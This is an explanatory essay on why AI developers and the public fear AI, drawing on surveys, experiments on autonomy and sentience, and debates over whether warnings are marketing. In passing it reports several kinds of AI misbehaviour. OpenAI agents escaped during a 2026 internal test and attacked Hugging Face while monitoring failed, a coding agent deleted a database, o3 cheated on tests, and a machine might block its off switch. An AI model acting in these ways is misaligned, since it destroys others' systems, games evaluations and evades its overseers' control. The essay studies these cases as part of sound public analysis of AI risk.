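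Larger surveys also show a divided field. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two results are not directly comparable, because someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2%, or who is worried only about jobs, might still want to slow down.

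### "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology", the best-known case for calm about AI. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in charge.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that people can control AI from outside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for an honest sales campaign or a fraud, so training can't make a model refuse only the frauds. Email filters and banks' checks on payments can stop many frauds, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between what a system can do and what people allow it to do. Hospitals and airlines adopt new technology slowly because of regulation and the consequences of accidents,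 and people are unlikely to give big tasks to a system that keeps misinterpreting small ones. They recommend methods that engineers already use with other machines, such as limiting access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

Kapoor also described to VentureBeat what he calls the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people can't use or regulate a system responsibly unless they fully understand how it works inside. He said many of the most effective safety methods don't require anyone to look inside the model. For example, one company separated its live data from its test data after its coding agent deleted a database. This safeguard works even if no one understands the agent.

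The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in July 2025 that people were not waiting for institutions. Doctors and lawyers, for example, had already begun using chatbots in their work. The caution of hospitals and airlines also could not have helped in the July 2026 incident, because the agents did the damage during a test inside OpenAI. The company had turned its safeguards off, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing.

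Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a failure of ordinary engineering discipline, which companies can fix by being more disciplined. But that depends on whether they will be disciplined while racing each other. OpenAI announced stricter controls in August, but in September it disclosed another escape and paused training a second time, according to Gioino. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that the most powerful models often run inside the companies without the safeguards and testing the public versions get.

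### The charge that the fear is marketing

Some critics think developers talk about their fear to sell products. Sceptics quoted by Fortune see the talk of threats to humanity as part of a push to make those products seem all-powerful. Quartz called Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI "a positioning statement" as well as a threat assessment.

David Sacks, an investor who used to advise President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". As Kahn (2026) explains in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, the charge is that Anthropic would use fear to persuade the government to pass strict rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with, which would drive out smaller rivals.

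Another investor, Gavin Baker, has nearly the opposite complaint, that Amodei's warnings have turned the public against AI and made business harder for the whole industry. If he is right, the warnings are poor marketing to the public, though they might still impress investors or customers who want the most powerful model available.

The companies do have a financial motive. In August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public.

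Coxon's resignation is hard to explain as a way of making money from Anthropic. He left two months before his shares in the company would have become his, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still has shares in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise their value. Paddo reports that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared. This shows that he planned the publicity, as people with a message usually do.

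In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he also wrote that many executives soften their language in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If the fear were only marketing, one would expect them to express more of it in public than in private. This is one man's account of private conversations, although two of his colleagues called what he wrote broadly accurate.

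People with no AI products to sell have similar fears. Yoshua Bengio is a professor in Montreal who shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and LeCun. In September 2026, he and Hinton wrote a paper with Pachocki, Clark and others warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. Academics may want attention or research money, but neither depends on selling AI products. Their agreement is good evidence that the fear is more than a sales pitch, though LeCun, who is also an expert, doesn't share it.

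The companies' calls for regulation and a slower pace are more ambiguous. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. That is a reasonable answer to Sacks, though a start-up that grows past the limit would still face the cost. A coordinated slowdown might also suit the leading companies, because they would stay ahead if everyone slowed down. Amodei presented it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

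### What would show that a company is sincere

Published warnings are weak evidence that a company is sincerely afraid, because a company that was only pretending would publish them too. Expensive actions are better evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose we first think a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and that 90% of sincere companies and 60% of cynical ones would publish a warning. Suppose also that 30% of sincere companies and 3% of cynical ones would hold back a finished product for six months.

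after a warning = 90 to 60, or 60% likely to be sincere

after holding back a product = 30 to 3, or about 91% likely to be sincere

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview was an action of this kind, although scarcity can also advertise a product. In September the company promised to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents, which a company with something to hide would dislike.

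In November Anthropic went further and promised that, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model to improve future ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of models to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to extreme danger. Six waits would add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step".

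If internal messages became public in a court case, people could check whether executives were more or less worried in private than in public. People could also check whether a company still supported a rule after it began to cost that company more than it cost its rivals.

Proving that these developers are sincere would not settle whether AI is dangerous. They could still be mistaken, especially if they spend most of their time with people who share their fears. And the arguments about opacity and faulty objectives would be just as strong if developers were making them to sell a product.

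### Why people build what they fear

If developers are sincere, it seems strange that they don't stop. They give several reasons, and most of them have more than one.

Many developers who fear AI believe somebody else will build it anyway. Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done his work, somebody else would have. Amodei argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Coxon thinks Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly.

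This belief can make itself true. Suppose two companies are racing, and the chance of disaster is 10% if both race, 6% if one does and 2% if neither does. A company that stops alone gives up its business and still leaves the world with a 6% risk. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing alone would not make people safe, even though together they cause most of the danger. That is a good reason to seek an agreement, but it does little to justify racing without one. Few others could do it, too, since Anthropic and OpenAI make the most capable systems. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

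Other developers want to influence how people build AI. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 interview, Amodei said that he and his co-founders left OpenAI because its leaders did not take the risks seriously enough. His fullest defence of that choice is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he describes a "Race to the Top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

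The main problem with this, which Amodei admits, is that a company has the most influence when it is in the lead, but taking the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, which worried them, and their new company ended up racing it. Whether this made the world safer depends on what OpenAI would have done without a rival, which nobody can observe.

Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is defence, because people will need powerful AI to secure computer systems and to stop dangerous agents in real time. Kahn objects that this is circular, because it answers the dangers of powerful AI by building more of it. The argument isn't entirely circular, since a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them before attackers exploit them. But defenders need to be able to trust their own system, and Pachocki says his company's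 main way of checking its models is getting weaker. He also warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Developers also expect great benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If so, people would die because of a delay, but rushing could cause more deaths. Suppose a year's delay would mean 10 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance by more than an eighth of a percentage point. Someone who thinks a delay wouldn't make AI any safer should oppose it, and whether it would is a large part of the disagreement between the two sides. Amodei concedes that AI companies have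 not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

The final explanation is money. Amodei has described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap", according to Quartz. The main objection is that the profits go to the companies' owners and staff, while everyone shares the risk, including people who never agreed to it. Money is also only a partial explanation, because it can explain why people build AI despite their fear, but not why they are afraid or why Coxon left before he could collect his shares.

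## Surveys and experiments to 2026: what the public fears and why

Hinton, Coxon and many other developers fear mainly that people will be unable to correct the systems they build. The public has a wider range of worries, and this is not the main one for most people.

### Answers in people's own words

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), by Kennedy, Yam and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, reports a June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, while only 25% rated the benefits that highly. The survey also asked people to give the main reason for their rating in their own words. The right-hand column below multiplies each share by 57% to convert it to a share of all adults.

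| Main reason for rating the risks high | Share of those who rated them high | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% |
| Unreliable information | 18% | 10% |
| People's ability to control AI | 17% | 10% |
| Crime and other malicious use | 11% | 6% |

Control was therefore the main reason for about one adult in ten. Some of those people were thinking more of slow governments than of disobedient machines. One man in his sixties, for example, wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI. But the figure leaves out people who fear losing control but fear something else more, and people who thought the risks were only medium.

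The most common reason people fear AI could apply even if AI did exactly what its makers intended. A schoolteacher told Pew that children might pass the hard part of learning on to AI. If a chatbot writes a perfect essay for a twelve-year-old, she misses the practice of writing it herself.

### Answers to prompted questions

Many more people express fear of losing control of AI when a pollster brings it up. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month,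 reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

These polls came more than a year after Pew's, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in between, so some of the difference may be a real change of opinion. Most of the difference probably comes from how the questions were asked. People asked about survival, jobs and crime in turn can say they are concerned about all three, which they can't do when asked for one main reason.

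A suggested answer also reminds people of things they would not have mentioned. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. When voters had to think of an issue themselves, 35% said the economy, compared with 58% when it was on a list.

The wording of the questions also affects how the results should be interpreted. A person who thinks AI is in no danger of escaping could still call human control extremely important, just as people who don't expect a fire want a fire brigade. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned, and the question was about what future systems could do.

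The unprompted answers are probably a better guide to people's everyday worries, while the prompted ones are more useful for predicting which laws they would accept. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

### Fear of AI and fear of the people using it

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers worried them more. Of those surveyed, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control. Voters leaned towards the economy, according to the think tank's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*.

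Many people also distrust the builders. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a May survey by CBS News/YouGov (2026), 78% said these companies want more power for themselves, and the same share said the companies want to replace workers. So someone can agree with Coxon that the race is dangerous without fearing the machines themselves.

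Developers' warnings could have caused some of the public's fear, but the burst of warnings in September 2026 had little visible effect on one broad measure of it. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a March poll by Quinnipiac in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. At the end of September, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow down, the figure was 53%. Fear of extinction could still have risen, since the question was only about daily life.

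Two polls on the speed of AI development don't show whether opinion held steady or became calmer between February and October, because the answer depends on how one treats people who weren't sure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said "too quickly" in February, and AP-NORC found that 64% said "too fast" in October. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while nearly all of AP-NORC's picked a speed. Among people who picked one, the shares were 75% in February and 65% in October.

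### Differences between countries and parties

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries. In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited. The share was about half in the United States and Italy but 16% in South Korea. People in these countries can use many of the same products, so differences in the technology are unlikely to explain much of the gap.

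Europeans' attitudes to robots became more negative well before ChatGPT, even though people had few robots. Timo Gnambs and Markus Appel found this change by comparing surveys from 27 European Union countries between 2012 and 2017.

Politics can also change people's opinions of AI, even though everyone faces the same technology. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% for Democrats and 56% for Republicans, while overall confidence had barely changed. In a September poll described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The obvious explanation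 is that a Republican president had backed AI in the meantime, though neither survey tests this.

Asking about "AI" in general also hides large differences between its uses. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. People tended to support AI that helps doctors make diagnoses and to be more sceptical of AI used for surveillance or to replace human judgement. Hardly any of the studies asked about artificial general intelligence, which many developers fear most. Nearly 60% of the studies were surveys and only about 12% were survey experiments, so researchers know much more about who is worried than about why.

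### Dread and unfamiliarity

The best-known psychological account of why people fear some technologies more than others is older than modern AI. From the late 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to pesticides, on many qualities. These qualities tended to fall into two groups. One, which Slovic called dread, is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom they harm. The other, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to take effect.

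Nuclear power scored high on both. In one study, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Dread was a much better predictor of people's views than the other factor. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

Loss of control over AI fits Slovic's description of dread almost word for word. Kennedy and colleagues also found that 57% of Americans felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their own lives, and 61% wanted more control. Both results are consistent with the wide support for regulation.

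The evidence that dread causes people to see a risk is weaker. The same people rated both the dread and the risk, and someone who already believed that nuclear power was dangerous would naturally call it dreadful. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg also pointed out that Slovic's correlations looked strong partly because they used group averages. He found that the qualities explained only about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk among individuals.

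Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation of the trend in the public's fear of AI. If people feared AI because it was new, they should have relaxed as they got used to it. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited, with the latest figure from Pew Research Center (2026):

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
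|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT became widely known. Concern then barely changed for three years while AI improved greatly. The public apparently reacted more to AI's arrival in ordinary life than to how capable it is.

Other surveys show a less steady pattern. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. These results could still fit Slovic's account, because AI keeps changing in a way that X-rays do not. Someone who got used to a chatbot in 2024 had no experience of agents that run commands on a computer.

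### Machines that seem to have minds

People may also fear AI because it seems to have a mind. *Irrational AI-nxiety*, a psychologist's essay in Quillette, argues that our ancestors lived among strangers who might kill them, so people evolved to be wary of any unknown mind. It compares fear of AI to fear of ghosts, which people imagine are always after us even though they have no needs and can't be hurt.

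This explanation is plausible, but no data support it, and he takes too much comfort from it, since a fear with an irrational origin can still turn out to be right. He expected AI to be as tame as a dog because people would choose its emotions. But when researchers trained a model on insecure code, it expressed admiration for Nazi leaders, which they had not intended.

Experiments can test which mental abilities make a machine frightening. In 2012, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found that people were more unnerved by a computer described as able to feel than by one described as able to plan, which suggested that the idea of a machine with feelings was what disturbed them.

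Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, separated autonomy from sentience more carefully. Across four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant that does calculations and summarises information. In some versions Corion was autonomous. It could turn itself on, and it once dropped its calculations to read about wind. In others it was sentient, meaning it could feel, and it enjoyed a cool breeze. Other versions stated that it was neither. Participants then rated statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people" from 1 to 7.

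The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, so a participant might read about a Corion that was autonomous but felt nothing, or the reverse. The effect sizes below are the difference between two groups' average harm ratings, divided by the typical spread of ratings. For the last two experiments, they are converted from the test statistics that Pauketat and colleagues published.

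| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not tested |
| 2 | 256 | not tested | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | no clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | no clear effect |

Autonomy raised the sense of threat in every experiment, but not by much. With an effect of 0.28, a random person who read about the autonomous Corion would see more harm in AI than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time. The largest and probably most reliable experiment found an effect of 0.11, which lowers this to about 53%, compared with 50% if autonomy had no effect.

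Describing Corion as sentient made it seem more threatening only in the experiment that left autonomy out of the description. In that experiment, participants who read that Corion could feel also rated it about 37 points more autonomous on a 100-point scale. When the text stated whether Corion was autonomous, describing it as sentient made no clear difference to the sense of threat. People may therefore be uneasy about machines with feelings mainly because they assume that such machines will also act autonomously.

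This is fairly close to the developers' argument. Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's paperclip machine feel nothing but are dangerous because they act on their own goals.

The experiments may underestimate how much autonomy matters. Corion was a harmless office assistant with an interest in wind, but the questions were about AI in general, so participants had to generalise from Corion to a threat to future generations. A description of the July 2026 attack might have had a larger effect. But autonomy never increased support for banning advanced AI, even in the experiments where it increased the sense of threat. Sentience increased that support in one experiment, reduced it in the next and did not change it in the last.

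### The effect of fiction

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota interviewed for the AP-NORC story, was most concerned about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Many people who think the public's fear is irrational blame films, and Theusch did bring up "Terminator" and say that people relate to it.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study ideas about AI at Cambridge, analysed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They found four recurring hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, people hope machines will free them from work but fear becoming useless, and they hope machines will give them power over others but fear the machines will rise up. Cave, Dihal and a colleague then described eight such hopes and fears to 1,078 people in Britain. Six of the eight made people more concerned than excited. A quarter of respondents thought "AI" meant robots.

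Their work shows that the public's fears resemble the stories, but not that the stories cause the fears, since writers also choose plots that match what their readers already fear. In *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse*, Lemay, Basnet and Doleck (2020) concluded that both the practical effects of automation and popular talk of killer robots influence anxiety about AI, but their evidence is also correlational. In 2018 Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have changed their minds, or people who enjoy such films may differ from others in some way that explains their opposition.

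To find out whether fiction changes how people feel about robots, researchers have to decide at random who reads a story. Martina Mara and Markus Appel did this with 75 visitors who were about to meet Telenoid, a pale, limbless robot with a humanlike face. Some first read a science fiction story about the robot, some read a factual leaflet, and the rest read nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than the others did. This shows that fiction can reduce unease as well as cause it, but one friendly story about one robot can't show how a lifetime of films like "The Terminator" affects people.

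Fiction also doesn't easily explain the timing. Stories about rebellious machines have been popular for a century, but concern among Americans rose by 14 points within about a year, and ChatGPT explains that rise more easily than any new story does.

### Johnson and Verdicchio's "AI Anxiety"

Johnson and Verdicchio's *AI Anxiety* (2017) argues more carefully than the complaint about films that fear of AI rests on confusion. It attributes the warnings of Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bostrom to three mistakes.

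They call the first mistake sociotechnical blindness, which is thinking about the program and forgetting the humans around it. A trading program does nothing until somebody connects it to a stock exchange, and a stock exchange has no purpose without companies and people who want money. They compare imagining AI carrying on without humans to imagining trading bots that keep buying and selling when nobody wants to make money.

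The second is confusion about autonomy. Human autonomy is the freedom to choose what to do. Computer scientists use the same word for simpler things, such as a program that responds to data its programmer never saw, or a robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round a flat. When other people hear that a machine is autonomous, they imagine that it has free will and its own interests. Johnson and Verdicchio accuse Omohundro of this confusion. In his example, a chess robot kills to avoid being unplugged, but they ask who "put the knife in the hand of the robot". To stab anyone, the robot would need arms, sensors and software to guide them, and somebody would have to build those or give it the means to get them.

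The third mistake is to skip straight to superintelligence. Many technical leaps and human decisions lay between the AI of 2017 and a superintelligent machine, and any of them could go another way.

Johnson and Verdicchio think anxiety should be directed at those who invest in AI, design it and decide when it has been tested enough. They accept that poorly constrained AI can get out of control, and that switching it off becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), they also say that the way AI researchers talk contributes to the confusion.

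Agents have made the question about the knife much easier to answer. To break into a computer, a language model needs permission to run commands, not arms, and companies give agents that permission for ordinary work. An agent can use the same tools to repair a website or attack one, so nobody has to equip it for harm.

Learned systems also weaken the point about autonomy. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that a program can be autonomous in the limited sense that its programmer can't know exactly what it will do. This limited autonomy is enough to make a program dangerous. o3 did not need free will to cheat on METR's tests, and a machine can find that blocking its off switch raises its expected score without having interests of its own.

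Johnson and Verdicchio's point about human decisions has held up best. Anyone looking for somebody to hold responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face can trace a series of decisions back to OpenAI, but will not find a person who decided to attack. Their advice to watch the humans is therefore sound, and people can follow it and still fear the agents.

The paper explains ordinary people's fears less well. Johnson and Verdicchio were writing mainly about famous alarmists and had no survey data. In the 2026 polls, most people seem well aware of the humans behind AI. They fear misuse more than autonomous agents, and they distrust the people who run AI companies. The Corion experiments do support the idea that the thought of an autonomous machine is frightening, but the participants weren't confused, because the text told them that Corion chose its own goals.

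### Whether knowing more reduces fear

If fear comes from ignorance, people who know AI well should be calmer. Some evidence supports this. In a March 2026 poll by YouGov (2026) and the Economist, 62% of those who had seen AI used but never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all adults. The Foundation for American Innovation also found that the heaviest users were the most optimistic.

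But people choose whether to use AI, and this choice alone could produce such a result. Suppose 50 people like AI and 50 dislike it, 40 of the first group and 20 of the second try it, and trying it changes nobody's mind.

users who dislike AI = 20 out of 60, or 33%

non-users who dislike AI = 30 out of 40, or 75%

Use appears to make people much more positive, although in this example it has no effect at all.

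In a Rutgers University survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, half of all Americans said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of those who use it every day. Since late 2024, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool had risen from 50% to 72%, while the share who said AI made them angry had risen from 19% to 30%. Rutgers recruited respondents online without random sampling, so small differences in its figures mean little.

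In the same survey, 82% of daily AI users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right on average and all adults got 48%. Using AI seems to make people feel better informed without making them so. But the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference in knowledge, because someone who guessed every answer would get half of them right on average.

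Being better informed about AI might not make people want more of it. In 2025 Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported, from data covering many countries and six further studies, that people with lower AI literacy are usually more willing to use AI. These people tended to consider AI less capable and less ethical than better-informed people did, and they were somewhat more afraid of what it might do to humanity. But they were also more likely to find it magical, and this awe accounted for their greater interest.

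Someone can therefore be afraid of AI and keen to use it, so surveys of AI use are a poor measure of how many people fear it. Tully and colleagues' result also gives some support to the idea that informed people are less afraid, but it is a correlation, and people who find AI frightening may avoid learning about it.

Young adults are a counterexample. In Pew's 2025 survey, 62% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over, and the younger group was more likely to think AI would make people worse at creative thinking and forming relationships. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Young adults also differ from older people in other ways. Many are looking for a first job, and the share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%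 in a year.

Opinion can also worsen while knowledge stays the same. According to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 47% of Americans felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI in April 2025, and 45% did in March 2026. Bloomberg Law reports that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points over the same period.

How learning about AI affects people's fear probably depends a lot on what they learn. Finding out that a chatbot produces its answers by predicting text may stop someone from thinking of it as a creature, while finding out that coding models cheat on tests gives them a new reason to worry. Field's short texts hardly changed experts' opinions, but a fairer test would give randomly chosen members of the public several weeks of lessons and question them again months later. It would need at least two separate courses, one on how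 training works and one on how trained systems have failed, because they might well have opposite effects.
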